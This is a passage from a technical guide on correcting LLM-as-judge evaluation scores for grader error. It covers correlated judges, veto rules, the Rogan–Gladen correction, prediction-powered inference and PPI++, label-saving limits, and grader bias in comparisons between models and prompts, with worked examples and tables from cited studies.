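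Replacing the repeated ratings with ratings from different models doesn't solve the problem if those models share errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. On 1,000 items with 100 human labels each, the models' majority vote matched the human majority 72.0% of the time. Independent graders with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%. Across all of Kohli's datasets, a latent class model for several graders and a vote weighted by accuracy closed at most 11% of the gap between the majority vote's accuracy and the accuracy expected from independent graders.

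### Agreement between models and agreement with people

When no gold labels exist, it is tempting to accept a grader if it agrees with other models as well as people agree with each other. Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, tested that standard on 1,182 answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages. Five models and three people rated each answer. The table gives the average correlation between pairs of raters:

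| What they rated | Two models | Two people | A model and a person |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Task quality | 0.530 | 0.474 | 0.418 |
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.356 | 0.357 | 0.207 |
| Hallucinations (invented content) | 0.349 | 0.364 | 0.239 |

On the last two criteria, which the researchers class as subjective, the models agreed with each other about as well as people did, but they agreed with people only 58% and 66% as well as people agreed with each other. On task quality, which had requirements a rater could check, the figure was 88%. An evaluator who looked only at the first two columns would have accepted the models on all three criteria.

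Averaging the ratings of several models helped, but each added model helped less. The researchers set one person's ratings aside, then compared those ratings and the models' ratings with the average of the other two people's. For task quality, the average of two models was at least as close as the ratings set aside. For the two subjective criteria, the researchers projected that even an unlimited number of similar models would not get that close, because the average moves towards what the models have in common. Task quality was the only checkable criterion in the study, so the contrast needs testing on other checkable criteria.

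### Voting rules for several graders

With more than two graders, evaluators often take a majority vote. This corrects mistakes that only a few graders make, but not those that most of them share, which it can even reinforce. In Kohli's main test, all nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. Independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. Some of the models' errors may be reasonable readings, because Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed.

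The majority vote also never beat the best single model by more than 0.2 points on any of the three language datasets, and on one it was 6.5 points worse. However, identifying the best model requires labels, so a majority vote can still be a reasonable choice for an evaluator without labels.

Different graders' votes on the same item are not independent observations. Hossain and colleagues repeatedly drew sets of 100 response pairs, with ten graders' votes on each pair, and tested whether the graders favoured one side. For one category of questions, they found a statistically significant result in 79% of the sets when they treated the 1,000 votes as independent, and in 52% when they treated each pair as one observation.

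If most graders are too lenient, a veto can work better than a majority. *Beyond Consensus* compared the two, using its 14 lenient graders' marks on feedback for student programs. Under the majority rule, feedback counted as valid if at least eight graders accepted it. Under the veto, it counted as invalid if at least four rejected it:

| Rule | Invalid feedback rejected | Largest error in a model's score |
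| --- | --- | --- |
| Majority | 19.2% | 4.8 points |
| Veto by four graders | 30.9% | 2.8 points |

The researchers obtained these results after repairing many of the graders' malformed outputs. Before the repairs, 9.7% of the marks were missing. The majority rule effectively counted a missing mark as a vote against the feedback, which raised the rule's largest error to 14.8 points. The veto was much less sensitive to missing marks because it counted only explicit rejections.

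The veto still accepted 69% of the invalid feedback. It produced good scores partly because it also rejected 4.5% of the valid feedback. About 92.5% of all the feedback was valid, so the false rejections (4.2% of all feedback) nearly offset the false acceptances (5.2%). If only 70% of the feedback were valid and the error rates stayed the same, the veto would accept about 88% of all feedback.

The researchers needed human labels to find that four was the best threshold, so an evaluator should not copy that number to another task. Lowering the threshold to one, so that any single grader could veto, would still have accepted about 26% of the invalid feedback, because all 14 graders missed it even after the repairs.

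## Correcting a score for the grader's errors

An evaluator who has measured a grader's sensitivity and specificity can estimate the tested model's accuracy from the graded score. The standard correction comes from medical screening, where a test misses some people who have a disease and flags some who don't, so the share of positive tests can differ from the share of people who are ill. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen showed how to adjust for this in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978). The same correction applies to a grader that rejects some correct answers and accepts some wrong ones.

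### The Rogan–Gladen correction

If a grader has sensitivity q1 and specificity q0, its expected score for a model with true accuracy θ is

p = (1 − q0) + θ(q0 + q1 − 1)

Subtracting the first term from the score and dividing by Youden's J, the factor that multiplies θ, gives the Rogan–Gladen correction:

θ = (p + q0 − 1) / (q0 + q1 − 1)

In the 1,000-answer example, the grader had a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.90 after adjudication, so J is 0.85. Suppose the same grader marks 2,000 new answers that no rule can check, and accepts 1,000 of them. The corrected score is (0.50 − 0.10)/0.85 = 47.1%. As a check, if 941 of the answers are correct, the grader accepts about 894 of them and about 106 of the 1,059 wrong ones, which adds up to the 1,000 it accepted.

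An evaluator who skipped adjudication and treated exact match as the truth would use a specificity of 0.815 and get a corrected score of (0.50 − 0.185)/0.765 = 41.2%, almost 6 points too low. The lower specificity makes the grader look more lenient than it is, so the correction removes credit for correct answers.

The 41.2% also differs from the score that exact match would have given the new answers, which is 44.1% if exact match again accepted 600 of every 640 correct answers. The apparent specificity of 0.815 depends on how many correct answers the anchor set contained, because exact match can wrongly reject only correct answers. The new set has fewer correct answers, so its apparent specificity would be about 0.855.

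Both calculations assume that the grader's error rates are the same on the new answers as on the anchor set. An evaluator has to check this assumption separately before using the correction on another benchmark.

### How uncertain the corrected score is

The graded score comes from a sample of answers, and so do the two rates used to correct it. The variance of the corrected score has a term for each:

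variance = [ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²·q0(1 − q0)/m0 + θ²·q1(1 − q1)/m1 ] / J²

Here n is the number of answers in the evaluation, m0 the number of wrong answers in the anchor set and m1 the number of correct ones. Dividing by J² is necessary because the grader compresses differences in true accuracy by a factor of J. Undoing the compression also magnifies the random errors. The 95% interval extends 1.96 times the square root of the variance on either side of the corrected score:

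| Interval for the 2,000 answers | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Raw score | 50.0% ± 2.2 points |
| Corrected, as if q1 and q0 were known exactly | 47.1% ± 2.6 points |
| Corrected, with q1 and q0 estimated from the anchor set | 47.1% ± 3.4 points |

The raw interval is narrower, but it runs from 47.8% to 52.2%, which excludes the true accuracy. In the last row, sampling of the new answers accounts for 59% of the variance, the estimate of specificity for 33% and the estimate of sensitivity for 8%. Grading more answers reduces only the sampling variance, so even with an unlimited number the interval would be ±2.1 points.

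This simple interval can be unreliable when the anchor set is small. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* notes that Rogan and Gladen's own interval, which uses a normal approximation, performs poorly. Lee and colleagues adjust the interval by adding one success and one failure to the counts behind each error rate, and about two of each to the evaluation's own counts. In the example, this only moves the interval from 43.7–50.4% to 43.5–50.3%. The adjustment matters more if a small anchor set has 20 wrong answers and the grader rejects them all. The simple formula then treats the specificity as exactly 1, with no uncertainty, while the adjusted one uses 21/22.

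Lee and colleagues tested the adjusted interval in the same simulations in which the raw score's interval had usually missed the true accuracy. With 200 anchor answers per test, the adjusted interval contained the true accuracy in about 95% of tests at every accuracy level.

Both versions assume that the answers are independent, which is false if, for example, a benchmark includes several answers to each question. A bootstrap, which recalculates the result many times on resampled data, can account for the dependence. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used one when correcting a model's judgments of whether pairs drawn from different reviewers of scientific papers were similar. In each of 10,000 rounds, the researchers resampled whole papers, drew new values of sensitivity and specificity to reflect the uncertainty in those estimates, and applied the correction again.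 The middle 95% of the results formed the interval. An evaluator could resample whole questions in the same way.

### When J is small or the labels are few

If J is zero, the graded score contains no information about the model's accuracy, and the correction would divide by zero. The interval is already very wide well before that point. The next table keeps the example's sample sizes and reported score of 50%, but uses graders with equal sensitivity and specificity:

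| Sensitivity and specificity | Youden's J | 95% interval for the corrected score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.90 | 0.8 | ±3.7 points |
| 0.80 | 0.6 | ±5.6 points |
| 0.70 | 0.4 | ±9.2 points |
| 0.60 | 0.2 | ±19 points |
| 0.55 | 0.1 | ±39 points |

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a grader this weak. Mistral Large graded Gemma 3 12B's answers to biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test. The estimated J was 0.09, with an interval from −0.06 to 0.25, and the interval for the corrected accuracy covered most of the range from 0% to 100%. Fiedler recommends reporting sensitivity, specificity and J with their own intervals, and making weaker claims when J is low.

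Even when J is high, the corrected score may be too imprecise to be useful if J was estimated from too few labels. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from HIV testing. Of 225 pregnant participants in a survey, 12 (5.3%) tested positive. A validation study estimated the rapid test's sensitivity at 0.941 and its specificity at 0.969, so J was 0.91 and the corrected prevalence was 2.4%. But the specificity estimate came from only 32 people without HIV. The standard error of the corrected prevalence was 3.7 percentage points, larger than the prevalence estimate, and about 80% of the variance came from uncertainty in the specificity.

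Having few labels can also produce impossible results. With the rates in the running example, any score below 10% gives a negative corrected accuracy, and any score above 95% gives one over 100%. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) applied the correction to a grader that checked whether recommended items were in a catalogue. For the film catalogue MovieLens, the specificity was estimated from three labels, and three of the four corrected figures were below zero. Impossible results can come from sampling error or from error rates that don't apply to the new answers. Setting a negative figure to zero would hide evidence of these problems.

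### How many anchor answers to label

Lee and colleagues consider a grader with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 that reports a score of 30%. They estimate that about 200 anchor answers are enough for an interval less than 10 points wide. This is an unusually easy case. The grader would report 30% for a model that got everything wrong, so the corrected accuracy is zero and the lower half of the interval is cut off. If the same grader reported 50%, the variance formula implies that nearly 900 anchor answers, half of them correct, would be needed even with unlimited graded answers.

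An uneven split can reduce this number. For accurate graders, Lee and colleagues derive the approximate rule

m0 / m1 = (1/p − 1) · √[(1 − q0)/(1 − q1)]

which assigns more labels to wrong answers when the score is low or false acceptance is the more common error. For the grader that reports 50%, it suggests 1.7 wrong answers for each correct one and reduces the requirement to about 750. An evaluator doesn't know q0 and q1 at the start, so Lee and colleagues suggest first labelling about 10 answers of each kind to get rough estimates.

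With too few anchor answers, the corrected score can be further from the truth than the raw one. In the running example, the raw score has a bias of 2.9 points and a typical error of 3.1 points once random variation is included. The corrected score has a typical error of 1.7 points. With only 100 anchor answers and the same share correct, the corrected score's typical error would have been 3.7 points. The raw score would then be the better guess, although its interval would still be misleadingly narrow.

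Another option is to label 1,000 of the new answers and ignore the grader. This would estimate the model's accuracy to within 3.1 points, slightly better than the 3.4 points from the 1,000-answer anchor set. The anchor set would be the better choice if the grader could mark many more than 2,000 answers. It also usually takes much less work to label, because a rule supplies most of the labels.

Lee and colleagues worked out when the correction beats direct labelling, assuming that every label costs the same and that the grader can mark unlimited answers. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, J has to be at least 0.71 for the correction to be better, and its advantage is greatest when the tested model is right about half the time. None of the seven graders they tried met this condition on data from Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two responses, but GPT-4.1-mini met it on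 AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

The correction can also make estimates less precise, as the Chatbot Arena results show. Lee and colleagues estimated how often people preferred each of six models' responses, using GPT-4.1-mini as the grader and 10% of the human choices as labels. The correction brought the average bias close to zero. The 95% intervals contained the true rate in 95% to 99% of trials, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

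### Subtracting the average error

If people can label some of the evaluation's own answers, there is a way to correct the score without estimating sensitivity and specificity. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed a general method for combining a few reliable labels with many machine predictions. For a graded evaluation, it measures the grader's average error on a random sample of labelled answers and subtracts that error from its score on the rest:

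estimate = grader's score on unlabelled answers − (grader's score on labelled answers − true accuracy on labelled answers)

Suppose a person labels 200 of the 2,000 new answers, chosen at random, and finds 98 correct. The grader accepted 104 of those 200, so its average error is +3 points. It accepted 896 of the other 1,800, or 49.8%. Subtracting the 3 points gives an estimate of 46.8%.

The correction works whatever pattern the grader's mistakes follow. Even if the grader is worse on long answers or on one topic, the random sample will still reflect its average error. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) explains that the estimate remains valid even when the predictions are poor, but that the predictions must be independent of the labelled data. An evaluator who rewrites the prompt until the grader agrees with the 200 labels should therefore use different labels for the correction,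 because the original 200 would understate the grader's error on the other answers.

The sample must also represent the whole evaluation. Labelling only the answers on which two graders disagree would exaggerate the average error. According to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), most applications to AI evaluation assume that the choice of what to label doesn't depend on earlier results, although some recent versions allow it to.

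Plain prediction-powered inference can be less precise than the labels alone if the grader is poor, because subtracting a noisy error adds noise. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, solved this by giving the grader's marks a weight, λ:

estimate = true accuracy on labelled answers + λ · (grader's score on unlabelled answers − grader's score on labelled answers)

With λ = 1 this is the original method, and with λ = 0 it uses only the labels. The best weight is

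λ = Cov(Y, Ŷ) / [(1 + m/N) · Var(Ŷ)]

where Y is the true mark (1 for correct, 0 for wrong), Ŷ is the grader's mark, m is the number of labelled answers and N the number of unlabelled ones. The weight is close to 1 for an accurate grader with many unlabelled answers, and falls towards zero as the grader's marks become less informative. In the example it is about 0.76, so the estimate is 49.0 + 0.76 × (49.8 − 52.0) = 47.3%. In large samples, PPI++ is never less precise than using the labels alone.

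### Why these labels must come from the evaluation itself

Subtracting the grader's average error on the labeled anchor set does not reliably correct a score. The grader scored the anchor set at 64.4% and the true accuracy was 64.0%, an average error of +0.4 points. Subtracting this from the 50% score gives 49.6%, but the true accuracy is 47.1%.

The problem is that the average error depends on how many answers are correct:

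average error = (1 − θ)(1 − q0) − θ(1 − q1)

With the example's rates, this equals 0.10 − 0.15θ. It is +0.4 points on the anchor set, where 64% of the answers are correct, and +2.9 points on the new answers, where 47.1% are correct. The grader's error rates are the same on both sets, but a larger share of the new answers is wrong, so it mistakenly accepts more answers and mistakenly rejects fewer.

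Lee and colleagues simulated this by fixing the tested model's accuracy at 50% and varying its accuracy on the labelled set from 25% to 75%. Prediction-powered inference was biased whenever the two accuracies differed, while the Rogan–Gladen correction stayed unbiased. For a grader with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, the average error formula gives an estimate of 40% instead of 50% when the labelled set's accuracy is 25%, and 60% when it is 75%.

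PPI++ could use the anchor set if its weight were chosen to remove this bias instead of to reduce variance. Fiedler proves that the required weight is 1/J, which turns PPI++ into the Rogan–Gladen correction. In the example, the correction gives 64.0 + (50.0 − 64.4)/0.85 = 47.1%. The weight 1/J grows without limit as J approaches zero, whereas the weight that minimises variance shrinks to zero. With the variance-minimising weight, PPI++ therefore relies on the labels when the grader is poor, but an anchor set has no labels from the evaluation.

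### How precise the methods are with the same labels

When the labels do come from the evaluation, all of these methods are available. The variance formulas give the following 95% intervals for 2,000 answers, 200 of them labelled, when the grader reports 50%:

| Method | Sensitivity 0.95, specificity 0.90 | Sensitivity and specificity 0.60 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Labels only | ±6.9 points | ±6.9 points |
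| Rogan–Gladen | ±5.1 points | ±36 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±4.5 points | ±9.1 points |
| PPI++ | ±4.1 points | ±6.8 points |

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that the last three methods come in this order in large samples, unless the grader is perfect. They also proved that, for correct/incorrect marks, no other method in the broad class they studied is more precise than PPI++ with the best weight. The Rogan–Gladen correction is less precise because it uses the labelled answers only to estimate the grader's error rates, while PPI++ also uses them as direct evidence of the model's accuracy.

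They then simulated sets of 2,000 answers with 1%, 5% or 10% labelled. All the corrected intervals contained the true accuracy about as often as they should, although the Rogan–Gladen intervals were often wider than necessary when there were few labels. PPI++ intervals were typically 35% to 55% narrower than those from plain prediction-powered inference. When the grader's sensitivity and specificity were both 0.6, the Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as the PPI++ ones. This difference is larger than the one in the table, but the simulations covered smaller labelled samples and a range of true accuracies.

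The researchers found a similar pattern in human choices between Claude Opus 4 and each of three other models. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 graded the responses, with J between 0.14 and 0.46, and 10% of the human choices served as labels. The 90% intervals averaged 76 to 96 points wide for Rogan–Gladen, 35 to 44 for prediction-powered inference and 27 to 30 for PPI++.

Each comparison had only 41 to 49 labels, and the standard interval from those labels alone would be about 23 to 26 points wide. PPI++ did much better than the other corrections here, but these graders were too weak for it to improve on counting the human choices.

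Lee and colleagues prefer the Rogan–Gladen correction and Chen, Lu and colleagues prefer PPI++, but the two groups make different assumptions about the labelled answers. Chen, Lu and colleagues draw them at random from the evaluation, and leave differences between the labelled set and the evaluation to future work. Lee and colleagues allow the labelled set to have a different share of correct answers, as long as the grader's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. An exact-match anchor set usually consists of questions from outside the evaluation, so the Rogan–Gladen correction is the right choice for it. If experts can label a random sample of the evaluation's own answers, PPI++ is the better choice. But PPI++ needs new labels for each tested model, and evaluators are often tempted to reuse one set of error rates for several models.

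### A limit on how many labels a grader can save

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) proved in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that when the grader is no more accurate than the evaluated model, no debiasing method can reduce the number of gold labels needed by more than half. The grader's accuracy is the share of its marks that match the gold marks, and the theorem assumes it is at least 50%. A debiasing method is any unbiased way of combining a random sample of gold-labelled answers with any number of answers that only the grader has marked.

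The proof first shows that the possible saving depends on ρ, the correlation between the gold marks and the grader's marks. At best, each labelled answer is worth

1 / (1 − ρ²)

labelled answers without a grader. PPI++ reaches this limit when the number of graded answers is unlimited. In the running example, ρ² is 0.72, so 200 labels could be worth at most about 710. With only 1,800 unlabelled answers, they are worth about 570.

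The second part of the proof shows that ρ² can't exceed one half if the grader is no more accurate than the tested model. Suppose the model gets 900 of 1,000 questions right and the grader is also 90% accurate, so it makes 100 mistakes. If it catches all 100 wrong answers, its 100 mistakes must all be rejections of correct answers. If it catches only 50, the other 50 wrong answers account for half of its mistakes, and the remaining 50 mistakes are again rejections of correct answers. Either way, half of its rejections are wrong:

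| Wrong answers caught | Correct answers rejected | ρ² | Most that 100 labels can be worth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 100 | 0.44 | 180 |
| 50 | 50 | 0.20 | 125 |
| 20 | 20 | 0.07 | 108 |

A less accurate grader would save even less. The grader in the first row has a J of 0.89, higher than the one in the running example, yet 100 labels are worth at most 180. The tested model makes so few errors that even a grader with a low false-rejection rate rejects as many correct answers as wrong ones. As the model's accuracy approaches 100%, the limit for the best possible grader approaches 200 but never exceeds it.

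Dorner and colleagues calculated the best possible saving in labels on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The graders answered the questions themselves and accepted responses that matched their own. Using a grader multiplied the value of the labels by less than two, and often by far less, except when leading models graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as the grader, the factor was below two for all six models. The researchers also replaced a grader's yes/no marks with the probability it assigned to each answer. This helped, but the factor stayed below two when Llama 3.1 405B graded the stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

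These models are old, but the theorem depends only on how the grader compares with the tested model, so it matters most for a new model that outperforms every available grader. The limit doesn't apply when grading is much easier than answering, for instance when the grader has a correct reference answer. In the running example, the grader is wrong on about 8% of the new answers and the tested model on 53%, which is why the labels can be as useful as more than three times as many. Dorner and colleagues also extend the limit to graders that are somewhat better than the tested model. If the grader makes at least ε times as many mistakes as the tested model, PPI++ can make the labels as useful as at most 2/ε times as many.

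Even a very large number of model-graded examples may reduce the need for human labels only modestly. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (Divekar, 2026) estimated how many of a product search system's top four results were relevant. Adding Claude 3 Sonnet's judgments on 60,000 queries to 30 human-labelled ones reduced the standard error from 4.45 to 3.50 points, about as much as labelling 48 queries instead of 30. Judging only 3,000 queries gave nearly the same precision as judging 60,000, because most of the remaining uncertainty came from the 30 human labels.

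## Checking a difference between models or prompts

Evaluators often care more about the difference between two scores than about either score, such as when they want to know whether a new model beats the old one or whether a change of prompt makes a model more truthful. When the same grader grades both, its mistakes cancel only if they shift both scores by the same amount.

Suppose models A and B answer the same 1,000 questions and each gets 600 right. The grader accepts every correct answer, but it also accepts 5% of A's 400 wrong answers and 20% of B's, which adds 20 answers to A's count and 80 to B's. A therefore scores 62% and B scores 68%. The grader marks 95% of the 2,000 answers correctly, but its errors create a six-point difference between two equally accurate models.

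### When a grader's errors cancel

The signed bias is the grader's average error on a model's answers, written here with α for the false acceptance rate, β for the false rejection rate and θ for the true accuracy:

b = α(1 − θ) − βθ

The error in a difference is the difference between the two biases:

reported difference − true difference = bA − bB

In the example, A's bias is 0.05 × 0.4 = 2 points and B's is 0.20 × 0.4 = 8 points, so B gains a false lead of six points.

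If α and β are the same for both models, the grader only multiplies the true difference by Youden's J, so it can't create or reverse a gap as long as J is positive. Unequal rates can do either. For example, if two models have true accuracies of 62% and 60%, the grader with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.90 would report a lead of 1.7 points when its error rates are equal for both. If it accepted 10% of the weaker model's wrong answers but only 5.5% of the stronger model's, the lead would disappear.

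Close comparisons are the least reliable, because a small difference in the grader's bias can outweigh a small difference in accuracy. *GAUGE* (2026) compared graders' preferences between AI agents with the agents' verified pass rates. As a grader, Opus 4.8 preferred the agent with the lower pass rate in 45% of pairs less than 5 points apart and 31% of pairs less than 10 points apart. When the gap was wider, it almost always preferred the agent with the higher pass rate. Some of the close pairs may have been ties that the pass rates couldn't separate. Even if an overall ranking holds up, as the top five did on MEMLENS, it is weak evidence about the order of any one close pair. On Omni-MATH-2, changing the grader moved the leading model to third place.

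### A prompt effect that shrank on matched cases

The same problem arises when one model answers under different prompts. Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, asked six models about 180 invented cities, films and scientists. Some prompts only asked the question, while others pressured the model, for instance by insisting that the film existed. An automatic scorer flagged responses that made unsupported claims about the invented thing. It used fixed rules where it could and sent ambiguous responses to a language model.

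To check the scorer, Crayton had another language model, Mistral Large 3, label 288 responses, 48 from each of six prompt conditions. The scorer's F1 was 0.916 overall. F1 combines precision and recall into one number, and many researchers would consider this value good enough. The errors looked less even when split by prompt. A false positive here is a flag on a response that made no unsupported claim:

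| Prompt condition | False-positive rate | F1 | Signed bias, points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spontaneous | 33.3% | 0.89 | +14.6 |
| Soft cue | 2.6% | 0.78 | −4.2 |
| Neutral | 4.0% | 0.98 | +2.1 |
| Existence | 9.4% | 0.88 | +4.2 |
| Confidence | 17.9% | 0.89 | +10.4 |
| Authority | 5.0% | 0.98 | +2.1 |

The Spontaneous and Existence conditions have almost the same F1, but their biases differ by about 10 points. Reporting a separate F1 for each condition wouldn't reveal this difference in bias, because F1 doesn't show whether errors raise or lower the score and doesn't count responses that the scorer correctly left unflagged.

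The individual rates are very uncertain. The 33.3% is 7 responses out of 21 and the 2.6% is 1 out of 38, and a test of whether all six rates were equal did not reject that possibility (p = 0.105). Crayton therefore checked the differences directly. For 300 combinations of model and question, Mistral Large 3 and a second language model, MiniMax M3, labelled the responses to four follow-up prompts. The table gives differences in the rate of unsupported claims, in percentage points, with 95% intervals:

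| Comparison | Automatic scorer | Mistral Large 3 | MiniMax M3 | Scorer minus Mistral |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expressing certainty that the model knows, vs neutral | +9.3 | +2.3 (−3.2 to 7.8) | +2.3 | +7.0 (1.3 to 12.8) |
| Also insisting that the thing exists and asking for an unhedged answer, vs neutral | +11.3 | +7.0 (2.1 to 11.8) | +10.7 | +4.3 (0.3 to 8.5) |
| The same prompt, vs telling the model to assume existence and answer directly | −16.3 | −16.7 (−22.3 to −11.1) | −19.0 | +0.3 (−3.3 to 4.0) |

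The last column estimates bA − bB for each comparison. The scorer overstated the first effect by about 7 points, and the remaining difference could easily be zero. It measured the third effect almost exactly, so the same scorer can be adequate for one comparison and misleading for another in the same study.

The reference labels came from language models, not from people or gold answers. The two models disagreed on 4.75% of the 1,200 responses, and changing seven of Mistral's 600 labels in the first comparison would reduce the 2.3-point difference it measured to zero. There is strong evidence that the scorer and both models measured the first effect differently, but establishing how much of the 9.3-point difference was false would require human labels.

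Crayton also tried correcting the second comparison with the Rogan–Gladen formula, using separate error rates for each prompt. The estimated difference fell from 11.3 to 3.2 points, but the interval was wide, from −14.6 to 19.7, because 48 labels per prompt were far too few. Detecting the largest gap in false-positive rates seen here would take about 20 responses per prompt that Mistral had labelled as making no unsupported claim, but detecting a 10-point gap would take about 292 per prompt.

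### Using one model's error rates for another

Labels are expensive, so evaluators may measure the grader's errors on one model's answers and apply the same rates to a second model. The correction that Lee and colleagues recommend allows this if the grader's sensitivity and specificity are the same for both. The two corrected scores then have the same specificity term, which disappears when we subtract one from the other:

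corrected difference = (pA − pB) / J

Using the same rates to correct both models' scores therefore only enlarges the raw difference. If the grader has put the wrong model ahead, the correction increases that model's lead.

When the rates do differ, correcting model A's score with model B's rates adds an error of

[θA·Δq1 − (1 − θA)·Δq0] / JB

where Δq1 and Δq0 are A's sensitivity and specificity minus B's. The numerator is the amount by which the mismatch shifts A's graded score. Dividing by J magnifies it, because the formula treats the shift as a real difference that the grader has compressed. A six-point shift becomes 6.3 points if J is 0.95, and 15 points if J is 0.4.

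Fiedler measured this on MMLU-Pro, where the multiple-choice answer key supplies the true marks. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered the questions, and Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B graded them. The graders saw each model's reasoning with the final answer letter removed, and judged whether it led to the correct answer without seeing the answer key. Fiedler used a random third of the questions to measure the graders' errors and the rest to test the corrections.

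Fiedler proposes ΔJ, the gap between a grader's J for one model and its J for the other, as a warning sign. Here it is Gemma 3's J minus Qwen's, with 95% intervals:

| Subject | Grader | J for Gemma 3 | J for Qwen 2.5 | ΔJ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics | Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 | −0.12 (−0.25 to 0.02) |
| Mathematics | Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 | 0.67 | −0.03 (−0.14 to 0.08) |
| Biology | Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 | −0.29 (−0.46 to −0.13) |
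| Biology | Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 | 0.53 | −0.35 (−0.51 to −0.19) |

The next table compares the estimates of Gemma 3's accuracy minus Qwen's, in percentage points. "Shared rates" uses labels from Qwen's answers only, as if Qwen were an existing model and Gemma 3 a challenger with no labels. "Separate rates" applies the same formula with each model's own rates, which takes twice as many labels. PPI++ divides the original number of labels between the two models:

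| Subject and grader | True | Raw | Shared rates | Separate rates | PPI++ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics, Mistral Large | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −3.7 (−17.6 to 8.1) | −0.9 (−8.4 to 5.9) |
| Mathematics, Gemma 4 31B | +0.3 | −3.8 | −5.7 (−10.6 to −1.0) | −0.8 (−8.6 to 7.2) | −0.8 (−8.3 to 6.0) |
| Biology, Mistral Large | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −0.2 (−63.5 to 52.8) | +14.9 (5.9 to 23.7) |
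| Biology, Gemma 4 31B | +4.8 | −11.5 | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) | −6.6 (−64.1 to 34.6) | +13.7 (4.2 to 22.4) |

The two models were practically tied in mathematics, but both graders scored Qwen higher, and using shared rates roughly doubled this false lead when Mistral Large was the grader. The intervals for the shared-rate estimates exclude zero, so a reader would wrongly conclude that Qwen was ahead.

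In biology, Gemma 3 was the better model, but the shared correction put it 33.0 points behind with one grader and 21.8 points behind with the other. Most of the mismatch in error rates was in sensitivity, as Mistral Large rejected 25% of Gemma 3's correct answers but only 1% of Qwen's. Because the correction used Qwen's rates, it treated nearly all of Gemma 3's rejected answers as wrong. The mismatch lowered Gemma 3's score by about 17 points, and dividing by Qwen's J of 0.38 increased the error to about 46 points. Gemma 3's corrected accuracy was 24%, compared with a true accuracy of 77%.

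Gemma 4 31B also rejected 25% of Gemma 3's correct biology answers, so the cause is probably something in those responses. The grading question may have contributed, because it covered whether the reasoning was accurate and sufficient, while the answer key contains only the correct letter. Rejecting a response with the correct letter for insufficient reasoning would therefore count as a false rejection.

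PPI++ ranked the models correctly in biology, but its estimates of 13 to 15 points were about three times the true gap, even with twice as many labels. Most of the excess came from chance in which questions were labelled. The reported error rates imply that Gemma 3 got 193 of the 239 labelled biology questions right and Qwen 163, a gap of 12.6 points, compared with 4.8 on the other 478 questions. PPI++ relies mostly on the labels when J is low, so it reproduces their sampling error.

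Sharing the rates can give wrong estimates even when ΔJ is near zero, as it did in mathematics, where the intervals for ΔJ include zero. One reason is that J adds sensitivity and specificity. A grader that is more lenient towards one model may have 10 points higher sensitivity and 10 points lower specificity for that model, which leaves J unchanged. On engineering questions, Mistral Large's specificity was clearly lower for Gemma 3 than for Qwen, by 16 points, but its sensitivity was about 5 points higher, which partly offset the difference, and the interval for ΔJ included zero. Sharing the rates gave Gemma 3 a lead of 20.8 points when the true lead was 1.2. It is better to compare q1 and q0 separately.

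Raw differences can also be right by accident. On law questions, Mistral Large's grades gave Gemma 3 a lead of 2.5 points, close to the true 2.6, although the grader's J was below 0.2 for both models. The grades overstated both models' accuracies by about the same amount, so the errors nearly cancelled.

### Why a grader treats models differently

Fiedler compared two small models, but stronger models and graders have the same problem. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Li (2026) studied 35 coding agents that tried to fix 250 real software issues. The projects' tests determined whether each fix worked. GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-6 Sol graded the fixes after seeing only the issue and the proposed code.

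On the same issues, all three graders accepted failed fixes from the stronger half of the agents more often than those from the weaker half, by 21 to 26 percentage points. A plausible explanation is that strong agents write wrong code that looks right. Persuasive summaries don't seem to be the cause, since showing the graders the agent's closing message made no measurable difference on average.

Li then compared 20 pairs of successive versions using each of the three graders, for 60 comparisons in total. In eight of them, the grader's interval showed an improvement but the tests' interval did not. From Claude Opus 4 to 4.5, scores rose by 4.0 points on the tests, with an interval from −1.2 to 8.9, and by 10 to 16 points according to the graders. Most of the eight improvements may still be real, since the test scores rose in six of them, but the graders made the evidence look stronger than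 it was.

Reusing the old version's error rates made 59 of the 60 comparisons worse. The average error rose from 3.8 points to 19.5 because J was low (its median for each grader was between 0.19 and 0.38) and the correction magnified every mismatch. The tests are also imperfect. A separate model reviewed test failures that most graders had accepted and disputed 23% of them. It did not dispute them more often for stronger agents, so test errors probably don't explain the pattern.

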